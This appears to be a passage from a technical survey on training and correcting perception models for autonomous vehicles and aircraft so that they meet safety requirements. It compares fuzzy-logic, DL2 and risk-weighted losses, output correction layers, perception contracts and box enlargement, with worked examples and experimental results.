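The choice of version matters even for the simplest requirement. Suppose a detector gives a traffic light a probability r = 0.8 of being red and g = 0.6 of being green. The table below also includes DL2, with a threshold of 0.5, and the semantic loss. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes the semantic loss as raising the total probability of all label combinations that satisfy the formula.

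| Translation of "not red or not green" | Loss | Value | Gradient for red | Gradient for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(r, g) | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(r + g − 1, 0) | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | r · g | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Semantic loss | −ln(1 − r · g) | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| DL2 | max(r − 0.5, 0) · max(g − 0.5, 0) | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every penalty except Łukasiewicz pushes harder against green, the colour with the lower predicted probability. If the light is green, the penalty makes the mistake worse, and only the ordinary loss can correct it. That loss depends on the label, so it can't correct the mistake on unlabelled images.

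The fuzzy losses also stay above zero after the requirement is met. When the detector scores red at 0.9 and green at 0.3, it reports only red, but the three fuzzy losses are still between 0.2 and 0.3. DL2's loss is zero because its formula includes the threshold.

None of the fuzzy losses significantly reduced the number of predictions with violations, but accuracy improved slightly. Averaged over the six detectors, frame mean average precision (f-mAP) at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 29.57 to 30.25 with the Łukasiewicz version, to 29.78 with the product and to 29.59 with Gödel. These averages slightly favour the fuzzy losses because they use the best of three values of α for each detector. The largest value, 100, was never the best.

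Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, examined whether the penalty helps more when labels are scarce. They first had to reduce its memory use. A straightforward program builds arrays with one entry for every combination of box, requirement and label. With 550,000 boxes from ten frames, 200 requirements and 50 labels, each array takes about 20 gigabytes, and the calculation needs five of them. Since most requirements mention only two labels, they process one label at a time and update only the requirements that contain it. The calculation for all 243 requirements then fits on a graphics processor with less than 25 gigabytes of memory.

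| Share of labelled data used | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (f-mAP) | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

The gains are largest with 10 or 20 per cent of the labels, as expected if the requirements supply some of the missing information. The product version has almost no effect. Stoian and colleagues report one figure per setting, from the training pass that did best on the validation data, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

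The product version did help in another experiment with 10 per cent of the labels. Stoian and colleagues trained without the penalty at first, then switched it on and added an equal amount of unlabelled video. This raised the f-mAP to 27.24, the best result of the three versions. The delay probably matters because an untrained detector's probabilities are almost arbitrary, so the penalty would suppress an almost arbitrary colour. Learning from less data was also one of the stated reasons for using requirements in *ROAD-R 2023*, a NeurIPS competition on the same videos.

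### Why violations remain after training

A flat region in the Łukasiewicz loss may explain part of the poor result on violations. Any one of 14 labels satisfies the requirement for a location. If each label has a probability of 0.1, the probabilities sum to 1.4 and the degree of truth is capped at 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, but no label comes near a threshold of 0.5, so the thresholded predictions still violate the requirement.

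The Łukasiewicz "and" is flat when its two inputs sum to less than 1. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, two values must equal 1 but both start at 0.2. The degree of truth is max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0, and it stays at 0 if either value changes slightly. DL2's loss is |0.2 − 1| + |0.2 − 1| = 1.6, and gradient descent on this loss increases both values.

DL2 has a different weakness with long lists. Suppose each of the 14 labels has a threshold of 0.5 and a predicted score of 0.1, which gives each a loss of 0.4. The product of the 14 losses is about 0.0000027, and the gradient for each label is about 0.0000067. The loss is correctly above zero, but it would have little effect on training. An engineer could use the smallest of the 14 losses instead of their product. The smallest loss is zero for the same predictions as the product, and its gradient does not shrink as the list grows.

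How a formula is written also affects the gradient. "X and X" and "X or X" both mean the same as X, but in DL2 the first doubles the loss and the second squares it. Writing the tolerance requirement as "X or X" gives exactly Cheng's squared loss. Stoian and colleagues list DL2 among the translations that do not depend on how a formula is written. This is true of which predictions have zero loss, but how training reaches those predictions still depends on the way the formula is written.

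Training can also reduce a product loss by making the wrong correction. Take the requirement "if the detector reports a vehicle, its box is within tolerance", which DL2 translates as "p < τ or the box is within tolerance". With p = 0.8, τ = 0.5 and a box 0.2 metres outside its tolerance, the loss is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Training can remove this loss by improving the box or by lowering p below 0.5, which makes the detector miss the vehicle. The mask avoids this problem because its condition depends on the label, which training cannot change.

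Even when a penalty is well behaved, minimising the sum of it and the ordinary loss may not bring the penalty to zero. Fischer and colleagues trained image classifiers with 16 combinations of dataset and requirement. The share of cases that met the requirement rose in all 16 but reached 100.00 per cent in only one. One requirement was that an image blended from two others should get correspondingly blended probabilities. On handwritten digits, the share of cases that met it rose only from 17.58 to 42.19 per cent. Ordinary accuracy usually fell slightly, but in the worst case, on pictures of clothing, it fell from 92.79 to 81.10 per cent.

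These classifiers improved far more than the ROAD-R detectors did. One reason may be that a ROAD-R prediction counts as a violation if it breaks any of 243 requirements, so meeting most of them does not help. The penalty may also have been too small, because Stoian and colleagues average it over all requirements and about 67,000 candidate boxes. With their weight of 10, completely violating one requirement in one box adds only 0.0000006 to the loss.

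### Recent work on differentiable logics

Researchers now call such translations differentiable logics. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) points out that fuzzy versions with the same syntax and range of values can behave differently in training. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues introduced a common language for defining and comparing these logics.

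*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) splits a requirement such as "for every image in this region, the output satisfies Q" into two parts. The first part defines the inputs to train on. Only Q becomes a loss, which is added to the ordinary training loss with an adjustable weight. An engineer can translate Q into a loss with DL2, fuzzy logic or signal temporal logic (STL).

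These choices have different effects when the requirement is a tolerance. In the STL version that *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes, "the difference is at most δ" has the value δ minus the difference. This value is at least zero when the requirement holds and grows as the difference shrinks, so maximising it without a cap keeps pulling predictions towards the label even after they meet the requirement. The gradient is also the same for every δ, so the tolerance has no effect on training unless the value is capped at zero.

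*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) covers methods that train a network directly on a stated safety requirement. It treats stating the requirement correctly and making the network satisfy it as separate difficulties. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) uses one formula both to train the network and to formally check it afterward. Verification can prove that the trained network meets the requirement, which a training penalty cannot do, but the network has to be small enough to verify, as with the runway detectors.

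### Enforcing requirements in the output

A system can also correct the detector's output to guarantee requirements that relate the outputs to each other, such as "not red or not green". Correction cannot guarantee a tolerance or "report every vehicle", because both depend on the correct answer, which is unknown while the car is driving.

Giunchiglia and colleagues corrected each prediction with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the strict conditions and as many optional ones as possible. The 243 requirements were strict and keeping each of the detector's 41 decisions was optional, so the solver changed as few labels as possible. Each correction took about a millisecond at most, so correcting 100 boxes would take up to about a tenth of a second.

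Accuracy fell in all six detectors, from an average f-mAP of 29.57 to 29.30. If a light was reported as red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, dropping either colour counted as one change, so the solver did not favour keeping the more confident label. The researchers then gave more weight to changing a label if the detector was confident about it and usually accurate on it. This raised the average to 29.64, with no detector worse than before. Combining this weighting with the Łukasiewicz penalty raised the average to 30.35.

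If the light in this example is actually green, the weighted correction will probably keep red, and the car will stop for no reason. If the light is actually red and the correction keeps green, the car may drive through it. The corrected output satisfies every requirement in both cases.

The correction can also be part of the network. For "not red or not green", a final layer could replace the probability of green, g, with the smaller of g and 1 − r, where r is the probability of red. With r = 0.8 and g = 0.6, green falls to 0.2. At any threshold of 0.5 or more, the detector then cannot report both colours. The network is trained with this layer in place, so it can adapt to it. But the layer always gives red priority. If green is at 0.8 and red at 0.6, it lowers green to 0.4, and at a threshold of 0.5 the detector reports red, although the network had rated green more probable.

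*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides such layers as a PyTorch package. The engineer supplies a file of logical rules or linear inequalities and places the layer after the network's output during training, at inference, or both. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised the f-mAP from 0.288 to 0.303, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

The guarantee covers only the rules in the file. In the package's traffic-light example, the rules against two colours all begin with "not traffic light". A prediction of red and green without the label "traffic light" therefore satisfies every rule. Rules that exclude each pair of colours unconditionally, as in ROAD-R, prevent this.

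Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, compared the two kinds of correction on artificial tasks, partly because they consider ROAD-R's requirements very simple. On their hardest yes-or-no tasks, an ordinary network broke the requirements in 10.46 per cent of its predictions. Correction by a solver raised accuracy by 3.86 points, and CCN+, the method behind PiShield's logical layers, raised it by 1.02 points. With 16,000 training examples, the solver still raised accuracy by 1.70 points, but CCN+ lowered it by 1.31. The researchers suspect that the layers do worse because they correct outputs locally, whereas the solver finds the nearest permitted combination.

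A third network did better than either without being given any requirements. It predicted the outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. Accuracy rose by 7.48 points, and violations fell to 1.12 per cent. A suitable network can learn many requirements because they are regularities in the data, but only a correction rules out the remaining violations. The tasks contain no camera images, so the ranking may differ for road scenes.

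Enforcing a requirement also makes it more harmful if it is wrong. With a penalty, enough labelled examples can outweigh a mistaken rule. But if a layer enforces ROAD-R's rule about cyclists, the detector can never report a braking cyclist, however many examples it has seen. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* studies formulas that language models write from descriptions. One formula permitted only 2 per cent of the label combinations it should have allowed, and so excluded most of the labels in the training data.

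## Setting the tolerance from the behaviour of the whole system

Engineers can take the value of a tolerance from a contract, from the spread among labellers or, with Cheng's buffer lemma, from the clearance that the planner keeps. These sources all leave out what happens after an error: the controller acts on the wrong estimate, the car moves, and the camera records a different scene. Engineers can include this feedback by calculating the largest error that a controller withstands in the worst case, or by calculating how much each error raises the risk of an accident and adding that risk to the loss.

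### A worst-case bound for lane keeping

Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the lane centre. At each time step the perception model estimates this offset with an error e, and the controller steers back by a fixed share k of the estimate. Wind and the slope of the road add a disturbance w. The next offset is

x − k(x + e) + w = (1 − k)x − ke + w

Let the error be at most Δ in either direction and the disturbance at most W, and let k lie between 0 and 1. The car has to stay within a margin M of the centre. In the worst case it is already at the margin, and the error and the disturbance both push it outwards. The next offset is then (1 − k)M + kΔ + W, which is no more than M if

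Δ ≤ M − W/k

With M = 0.5 metres, W = 0.05 metres and k = 0.2, the tolerance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 metres. A larger tolerance would be unsafe. If the model constantly places the car 0.25 metres too far left and the wind constantly pushes it 0.05 metres to the right, the car already drifts towards an offset of exactly 0.5 metres.

The tolerance depends heavily on the controller. With k = 0.4 it rises to 0.375 metres, and with k = 0.1 it falls to zero, because the wind alone can then push the car to the margin. The formula leaves out delays, so the tolerance it gives always increases with stronger steering. A real car that steers hard on an old estimate can swing from side to side.

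### A tolerance that changes with the offset

A single Δ has to suit the most dangerous position, so it is stricter than necessary everywhere else. If p = x + e is the estimate, the next offset is x − kp + w. It stays within the margin for every permitted disturbance if p lies between

(x − M + W)/k and (x + M − W)/k

| True offset | Acceptable estimates | Acceptable errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (centre) | −2.25 to 2.25 m | −2.25 to +2.25 m |
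| 0.25 m right | −1.00 to 3.50 m | −1.25 to +3.25 m |
| 0.5 m right | 0.25 to 4.75 m | −0.25 to +4.25 m |

At the right-hand margin, the model may understate the offset by only 0.25 metres but overstate it by 4.25 metres. An understated offset makes the car steer back too weakly, while an overstated one makes it steer back too strongly. The interval distance from the label-dependent loss can express this tolerance directly:

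```python
loss = dist(p, (x - M + W) / k, (x + M - W) / k)
```

Here `x` is the labelled offset. The loss is zero if the estimate would keep the car within the margin for one more step. An engineer would still need a second, tighter requirement for comfort, because an estimate of 4.75 metres would send the car from near one margin to near the other in a single step. The labels also have to be more accurate than with a fixed tolerance, because the ends of the interval move five times as far as the label does. A label error of 5 centimetres shifts them by 25 centimetres.

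### Perception contracts

Real steering is more complicated than a simple multiplication, so engineers usually have to compute the acceptable estimates numerically. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign did this for a small electric vehicle in a simulator (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, EMSOFT 2022). The group examined LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. Other software converts these markings into the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane, and a standard steering controller uses both numbers.

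They divided the possible positions, up to 1.2 metres from the centre, and headings, up to 15 degrees from straight ahead, into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, the method has three steps:

1. A linear regression finds the network's typical estimate for each true position and heading, including any constant bias.
2. An optimiser searches for the nearest estimate that would make the controller break the safety requirement. The distance to it sets the radius of a safe region around the typical estimate.
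3. At least 300 simulated images show how often the network's real estimates fall inside that region.

If all estimates lie in their safe regions, the vehicle is provably safe in the mathematical model. Hsieh and colleagues also checked the controller's C code with a verification program. In several cells of the finest division, more than 90 per cent of the estimates were inside the safe region. They warn that this share is not the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the images may not occur in the same proportions on a real road.

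The share was close to zero near the lane centre, even though the vehicle is safest there. This is because the researchers required that the vehicle's combined error in position and heading never grow. In the lane-keeping example without wind, that requirement allows an estimation error no larger than the current offset, so a car 10 centimetres from the centre gets a tolerance of 10 centimetres, and a car at the centre gets none. When the researchers required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit, the failures near the centre disappeared, but those in the corners, where the vehicle is far to one side or pointing the wrong way, remained. A training tolerance derived from the first requirement would force the network to be most precise near the centre, where precision matters least.

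Hsieh and colleagues used the safe regions only for verification and left the network unchanged. Mitra's group now calls such a set of acceptable estimates a perception contract. The set must contain all of the network's estimates, and every estimate in it must keep the vehicle safe. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a landing aircraft and to a drone flying through gates. Their contracts are also specifications for testing, and their method can find conditions, such as a low sun, that may make the system unsafe.

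### Errors that grow away from the training data

The lane-keeping formula assumes that the error never exceeds Δ, but a network's estimates usually get worse in situations unlike its training data. A wrong estimate can push the car into such a situation, where the next estimate is even worse. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition under which errors cannot build up in this way.

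They assume that the error grows by at most S for each metre away from the nearest training example. They estimate S by sampling many points around each example, taking the steepest growth they find and adding a margin for the gaps between samples. They also calculate how far a perception error of a given size can push the vehicle off course.

In the lane-keeping example, a constant error of 1 metre shifts the car by 1 metre, and the wind shifts it by up to W/k = 0.25 metres. Suppose all training images come from the lane centre, where the error is at most 0.1 metres, and let S = 0.3. The largest offset d then satisfies

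d ≤ 0.25 + (0.1 + 0.3d)

The bracket is the largest perception error at offset d. Solving for d gives 0.35/0.7 = 0.5 metres, and the error is at most 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 metres. These equal the margin and the tolerance from the first calculation. With S = 0.5 the offset could reach 0.7 metres, and with S = 1 or more the calculation gives no limit. The measurements of S must also cover offsets up to at least d, because the error could grow faster beyond the measured range.

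The paper's formula for the largest error omits the factor S in front of the deviation that the vehicle would have with perfect perception. Here it would give 0.5 metres instead of 0.25, which is only overcautious, but for S above 1 it can give too small a value.

Dean and colleagues used the bound to design the controller and trained the perception model conventionally. They tested three such models, one on artificial images of a moving circle and two on dashboard images from CARLA, in 200 runs each. Controllers designed with the bound kept the system near the training data, while conventional controllers let it drift away until perception and control both failed. The tests used a very simple motion model, in which the controller sets the acceleration in each direction separately, so they do not include the limits of real steering.

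### Correcting the estimate while driving

A perception contract starts from the true position, which the car doesn't know while it is driving. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore reverses the direction and learns an error bound for each perceived value. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) presents a related method for adaptive cruise control, in which a second network learns to predict which true states could have led to the current estimate. The network's weights are random, so querying it many times produces a range of states. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the true one.

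This is safe if the true state is in the range and any action that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others. The second condition is plausible for braking, since braking hard enough for the shortest possible gap is also enough for a longer one. It is harder to meet for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of the lane, the correction for one edge is wrong for the other.

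The researchers tested 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers in CARLA. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real perception model, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction prevented 33 of these failures. The corrected runs took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception.

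Miao and colleagues trace the remaining 12 failures to true states outside the predicted range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases. But the failures also depended strongly on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

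All three controllers used the same perception model on the same roads, so the differences suggest that some controllers tolerate larger errors than others, or that some steer the car into situations where the predicted ranges are less reliable.

The correction changes the estimate but not the training of the perception model. Related studies also deal with errors after training. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates error bounds that vary with the state for a network trained with mean squared error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), on aircraft taxiing, sets aside 15 per cent of its data to calibrate the network's errors. None of these studies tests whether training with a controller-derived tolerance produces a safer network.

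### Computing risk backwards

A worst-case bound divides errors into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Corso, Katz and colleagues, in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (NeurIPS 2022), instead assign each error a risk that depends on the situation, and they use this risk in training.

The calculation requires a model of how the system moves, the controller, a penalty for bad outcomes and an estimate of how often the perception model makes each error. It starts at the last time step, where the penalty is known, and works backwards. The risk of an error now is the average penalty that follows it, assuming the perception model keeps making errors at the estimated rates.

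For example, two aircraft are on a collision course, and the camera on one detects the other with a probability of 0.6 each second. After a detection, the aircraft with the camera needs two seconds to climb out of the way.

| Seconds left | Collision risk if detected now | Collision risk if missed now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

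A miss matters most when there is just enough time left to react. With one second left, the collision happens whether or not the detector misses. With two seconds left, a miss makes the collision certain. With three, the detector has one more chance after a miss, and it fails with a probability of 0.4. With four, it has two more chances, so the risk of a collision is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The estimate of the usual errors may be wrong, especially before the new perception model exists. Corso and colleagues therefore allow a more cautious measure, conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average. At α = 0.5, a miss with three seconds left has a risk of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, because collisions make up 0.4 of all outcomes and all of them fall in the worst half. Too much caution can remove information that training needs. At α = 0.9,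 the risk of a miss is 1 with two, three or four seconds left, so the measure no longer shows which of these misses matters most.

### Adding the risk to the loss

The new loss adds the risk to the ordinary one:

L_R = L(s, ŝ) + λ · ρ(s, ŝ − s)

where s is the true state, ŝ the estimate, ρ the risk of the error ŝ − s in that state, and λ the weight of the risk term. If the risk in some state is the same for every error, its gradient is zero, and only the ordinary loss affects training there.

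Corso and colleagues first used an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. The perception model estimates its angle and speed from two successive camera images. If the rod is at rest and leans 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to one side, errors of +0.2 and −0.2 have the same squared error but opposite effects. Their printed control rule and physical constants give these values:

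| Error in radians | Perceived angle | Motor torque | Resulting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 rad/s² away from upright |
| 0 | 0.2 | −1.1 N·m | 0.3 rad/s² towards upright |
| +0.2 | 0.4 | −2 N·m (the limit) | 3.0 rad/s² towards upright |

An error of −0.2 makes the rod appear upright, so the motor does nothing while the rod falls, whereas an error of +0.2 only makes the motor push back harder than necessary.

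The backward calculation produces a table of risks for a grid of states and errors. Training requires the slope of the risk as the error changes, but the researchers' software had no simple way to calculate gradients through interpolated table values. For each value of α, they therefore trained a small network with 64 hidden units to reproduce the table. Gradients can pass through this network to the estimate and then to the perception model's weights. The network must reproduce the table's slopes as well as its values, because a slope with the wrong sign would push the estimate in the dangerous direction.

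The risk term can also make the loss smallest at an estimate that differs from the label. Suppose the risk near zero error falls by 0.5 for each radian by which the model overestimates the angle. With squared error and λ = 0.4, the loss is smallest at an error of +0.1 radians. The trained model would overestimate the angle even in images where it could estimate it exactly. As with EC-IoU, no particular loss value shows that a requirement has been met.

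In the experiment, the pendulum failed if it leaned more than 45 degrees, and each run lasted at most 500 steps. When the perception model was trained on 10,000 noisy images with squared error, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 234 steps. With the risk term, it stayed up for an average of 492. Each average is over five trained models, and the standard errors are 62 and 6 steps, respectively.

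Corso and colleagues also used the risk to choose training images, favouring states in which the worst error is much riskier than no error. With only 50 training examples, this raised the average from 152 steps to the maximum of 500.

These are the best results from five settings of α, and the best setting differed between the two experiments. The setting that gave 492 steps with the loss gave only 334 with the chosen images. The weakest setting gave 391 and 273 steps. Every setting beat the baseline, but an engineer who cannot try several in a simulator should expect a smaller gain.

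### Detecting other aircraft

The main experiment is on avoiding collisions between aircraft. A YOLOv5 detector with 7.2 million parameters draws a box around each aircraft it finds in a camera's images. The aircraft carrying the system then contacts the detected one electronically to get the rest of the information it needs, and a controller decides whether to climb, descend or continue. Missing the other aircraft is therefore the only perception error that raises the collision risk in this set-up.

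Comparing the detector's confidence p̂ with the class threshold gives no useful gradient, so the researchers interpolated between the two risks:

ρ = p̂ · (risk if detected) + (1 − p̂) · (risk if missed)

The gradient with respect to p̂ is the difference between the two risks, which comes from the table, so this formula needs no learned copy.

They trained detectors in four ways, three times each, always on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. They then evaluated the detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters, all nearly head-on. Without avoiding action, every encounter would bring the aircraft within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

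| Training | Near mid-air collisions compared with the baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk term in the loss | Slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Images chosen by risk | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Precision is the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the detector finds. Both hardly changed, so the safer detectors found aircraft more often at the moments that mattered for safety, rather than just reporting more aircraft everywhere.

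Most of the gain came from the choice of images, possibly because the risk term, like the penalty on p in the vehicle loss, hardly corrects the detector when it misses an aircraft completely, if a sigmoid produces p̂. Multiplying each image's cross-entropy by its risk difference would correct these misses much more strongly, but Corso and colleagues did not try this.

The images chosen by risk may also have produced a gain simply because they resemble the test encounters more closely than the baseline images do. The researchers drew the speeds and headings for these images from the same ranges as in the test encounters, while the baseline images show the other aircraft at random positions in the field of view. A third set, with the same speeds and headings but no weighting by risk, would separate this effect from that of the risk weights.

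The researchers say their method does not guarantee safety. The encounters follow straight lines. The additional 4-percentage-point gain from combining the two techniques comes from comparing three training runs per setup.

### Driving rules as rewards

The risk calculation needs a model simple enough to work through backwards, but the method in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) needs only a simulator that runs forwards. It trains the perception model by reinforcement learning, rewarding its detections according to how the car drives when it uses them.

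The method builds on rulebooks, which describe safe driving as a ranked list of rules. Each rule gives a score of zero if the car complies and a higher score for a worse violation. Fan and colleagues used four rules without their ranking:

- Collision: the square of the car's speed at each time step in which it touches an object.
- Clearance: the number of metres by which the car is closer than the distance it needs to stop safely.
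- Unnecessary braking: the strength of any braking when the road ahead is clear enough.
- Progress: the shortfall in acceleration when the road ahead is clear enough.

At 10 metres per second and a comfortable braking rate of 4 m/s², the car needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop for a pedestrian. If the pedestrian is 10 metres away, the clearance score is 2.5 for that time step. A collision at the same speed adds 100 per step. Because the method adds the scores, how much each rule counts depends on the units of its score, although the ranking was meant to determine this.

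The detector, PIX2SEQ, describes each box with five symbols, four for its edges and one for its class, and gives a probability for each possible symbol. During training, the program samples symbols from these probabilities and passes the resulting boxes to the controller. The simulator then moves the car, and the rules determine the reward from the result. The update multiplies this reward by the gradient of the logarithm of each symbol's probability, so the controller, the simulator and the rules don't need to be differentiable.

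The method is closer to conventional training than its name suggests. When a wrong box leads to a violation, the program replaces it with the labelled box and uses the violation score as the reward, so training raises the probability of the correct answer in proportion to that score. In effect, this is cross-entropy with weights from a simulator, and it still needs a correct label for every object.

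The researchers fine-tuned three versions in CARLA, one with a reward for accurate boxes, one with the rule scores and one with both. They tested them on a different map, in clear weather and in fog. Lower scores are better:

| Reward | Collision score, clear | Total score, clear | Collision score, fog | Total score, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate boxes | 42.8 | 105.6 | 303.6 | 479.3 |
| Rules | 25.1 | 76.5 | 47.4 | 129.4 |
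| Both | 45.7 | 102.3 | 86.1 | 164.0 |

In clear weather, the version trained on the rules correctly detected 84 per cent of the objects the rules consider, which are those ahead in the same lane. The version trained for accurate boxes detected 54 per cent. For all other objects, the version trained on the rules detected 58 per cent and the version trained for accurate boxes detected 66 per cent. This shift towards objects ahead in the same lane is intended, although an object in the next lane can move into the car's path a moment later.

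The violation scores are weaker evidence. A single collision at 10 metres per second that lasts three time steps adds 300 points, which is more than the difference in collision scores in fog. Fan and colleagues don't report the number of test scenarios or how much the results varied, so a few crashes could explain the result.

Rule-based rewards have since spread to models that output driving actions directly. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores of the traffic rules that apply in each scene and subtracts a penalty for deviating from an expert driver. It uses this reward to fine-tune the driving actions, so there is no separate perception error to set a tolerance for.

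### What each method depends on

| Method | Knowledge of the controller and the vehicle | Images | Where the result is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | Equations that an optimiser can solve | At least 300 per cell | Verification |
| Dean and colleagues | A linear model of the vehicle | Dense samples around the training data | Controller design |
| Miao and colleagues | A controller that is safe with perfect perception | 5,000 pairs of estimate and true state | Correction while driving |
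| Corso and colleagues | A model simple enough for the backward calculation | Simulated images of chosen situations | Training |
| Fan and colleagues | Only the ability to run both | A complete driving simulator | Training |

The EC-IoU loss that Liao and colleagues added to SparseDrive needs none of this, because its weights depend only on distance from the vehicle. However, those weights also cannot reflect how the car would react to an error.

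A tolerance derived from a controller is valid only for that controller. In the lane-keeping example, lowering k from 0.2 to 0.12 to make the steering gentler reduces the tolerance from 25 to 8 centimetres. A network that met the old tolerance may now be unsafe, even though the network itself hasn't changed. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the tolerance whenever the controller, the vehicle or the permitted speed changes.

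The risk function also depends on how often the perception model is assumed to fail later. In the two-aircraft example, raising the detector's success rate to 0.9 lowers the risk from a missed detection with three seconds left from 0.4 to 0.1. Training changes the success rate, so the risks used to guide training need recalculating.

Mistakes in the model also affect the two methods differently. If the worst-case calculation underestimates the wind, the proof no longer holds, but training with a symmetric tolerance still moves estimates toward the label. A risk function is designed to move estimates toward the side it rates as safer. If the vehicle model is wrong about which side is safer, training makes dangerous errors more likely, and a test in the same simulator would not reveal the problem. Engineers therefore need at least one test that does not share the training model's assumptions,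 such as one on recorded drives or in a second simulator with different vehicle dynamics.

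## Enlarging boxes after training and measuring the errors that remain

Whatever the loss function, zero loss on the training images is weak evidence that a network will perform well on new ones, because a large network can reach zero partly by memorising the training images. Of two detectors with zero tolerance loss on the same 10,000 training images, one may break the tolerance on 1 per cent of new images and the other on 20 per cent. Theorists have derived upper limits on how much the error can rise from training images to new ones, but Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, describe these limits as often too loose for industrial use. The guarantee for Cheng's lane-centre network needs no such limit, but it covers only images whose features nearly match those of a training image.

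Engineers therefore need held-out data, labelled images not used for training or choosing settings, to measure how often the finished detector's errors exceed the tolerance. They can also compensate for the remaining errors by enlarging every predicted box before it reaches the planner.

### The growth needed for a given IoU

The buffer lemma for PIXOR starts from a separate tolerance for each output, whereas *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) starts from the IoU. The paper calculates how much a predicted box must grow to contain the labelled box if their IoU is at least a given value. The enlargement multiplies the width and height by the same factor and leaves the centre in place.

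One dimension is enough to derive the factor. Suppose a vehicle extends from 0 to 4 metres and the detector predicts an interval from 0 to 2 metres. The two share 2 metres and together cover 4, so their IoU is 0.5. The predicted interval has its centre at 1 metre and reaches 1 metre to either side. To include the end of the vehicle at 4 metres, it has to reach 3 metres to either side, three times as far. For a vehicle of length 1 and a prediction that covers only its first part, the length of that part equals the IoU, and

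factor = (1 − IoU/2) / (IoU/2) = 2/IoU − 1

The enlarged interval runs from −2 to 4 metres, so it also blocks 2 metres of free space at the end that the detector placed correctly. The interval has to grow equally at both ends because nobody knows during driving which end is wrong.

Other errors with the same IoU need less enlargement. A predicted interval of the correct length that is shifted by a third of its length has an IoU of 0.5, and enlarging it by a factor of 1.67 is enough to cover the true interval.

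Schuster and colleagues prove that the same factor, (2 − IoU)/IoU, is sufficient for rectangles and that no smaller factor always works. The area the two boxes share must be at least the IoU times the labelled area. If the shared part covers a fraction a of the labelled width and a fraction b of the labelled height, then a · b is at least the IoU. Since neither fraction can exceed 1, neither can be smaller than the IoU, so each dimension is no worse than the one-dimensional case. But enlarging both dimensions by a factor of 3 makes the area nine times as large.

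They compared this worst case with the growth that a small YOLOv5 detector actually needed on its training images, which came from the driving simulator CARLA. The figures are for the width of cars:

| IoU at least | Worst-case factor | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.67 | 2.36 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

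Most boxes needed very little enlargement, but a few needed a great deal. At an IoU of 0.5 or more, even a factor six standard deviations above the average, 1.78, would leave part of at least one car uncovered, because the largest measured factor is about ten standard deviations above the average.

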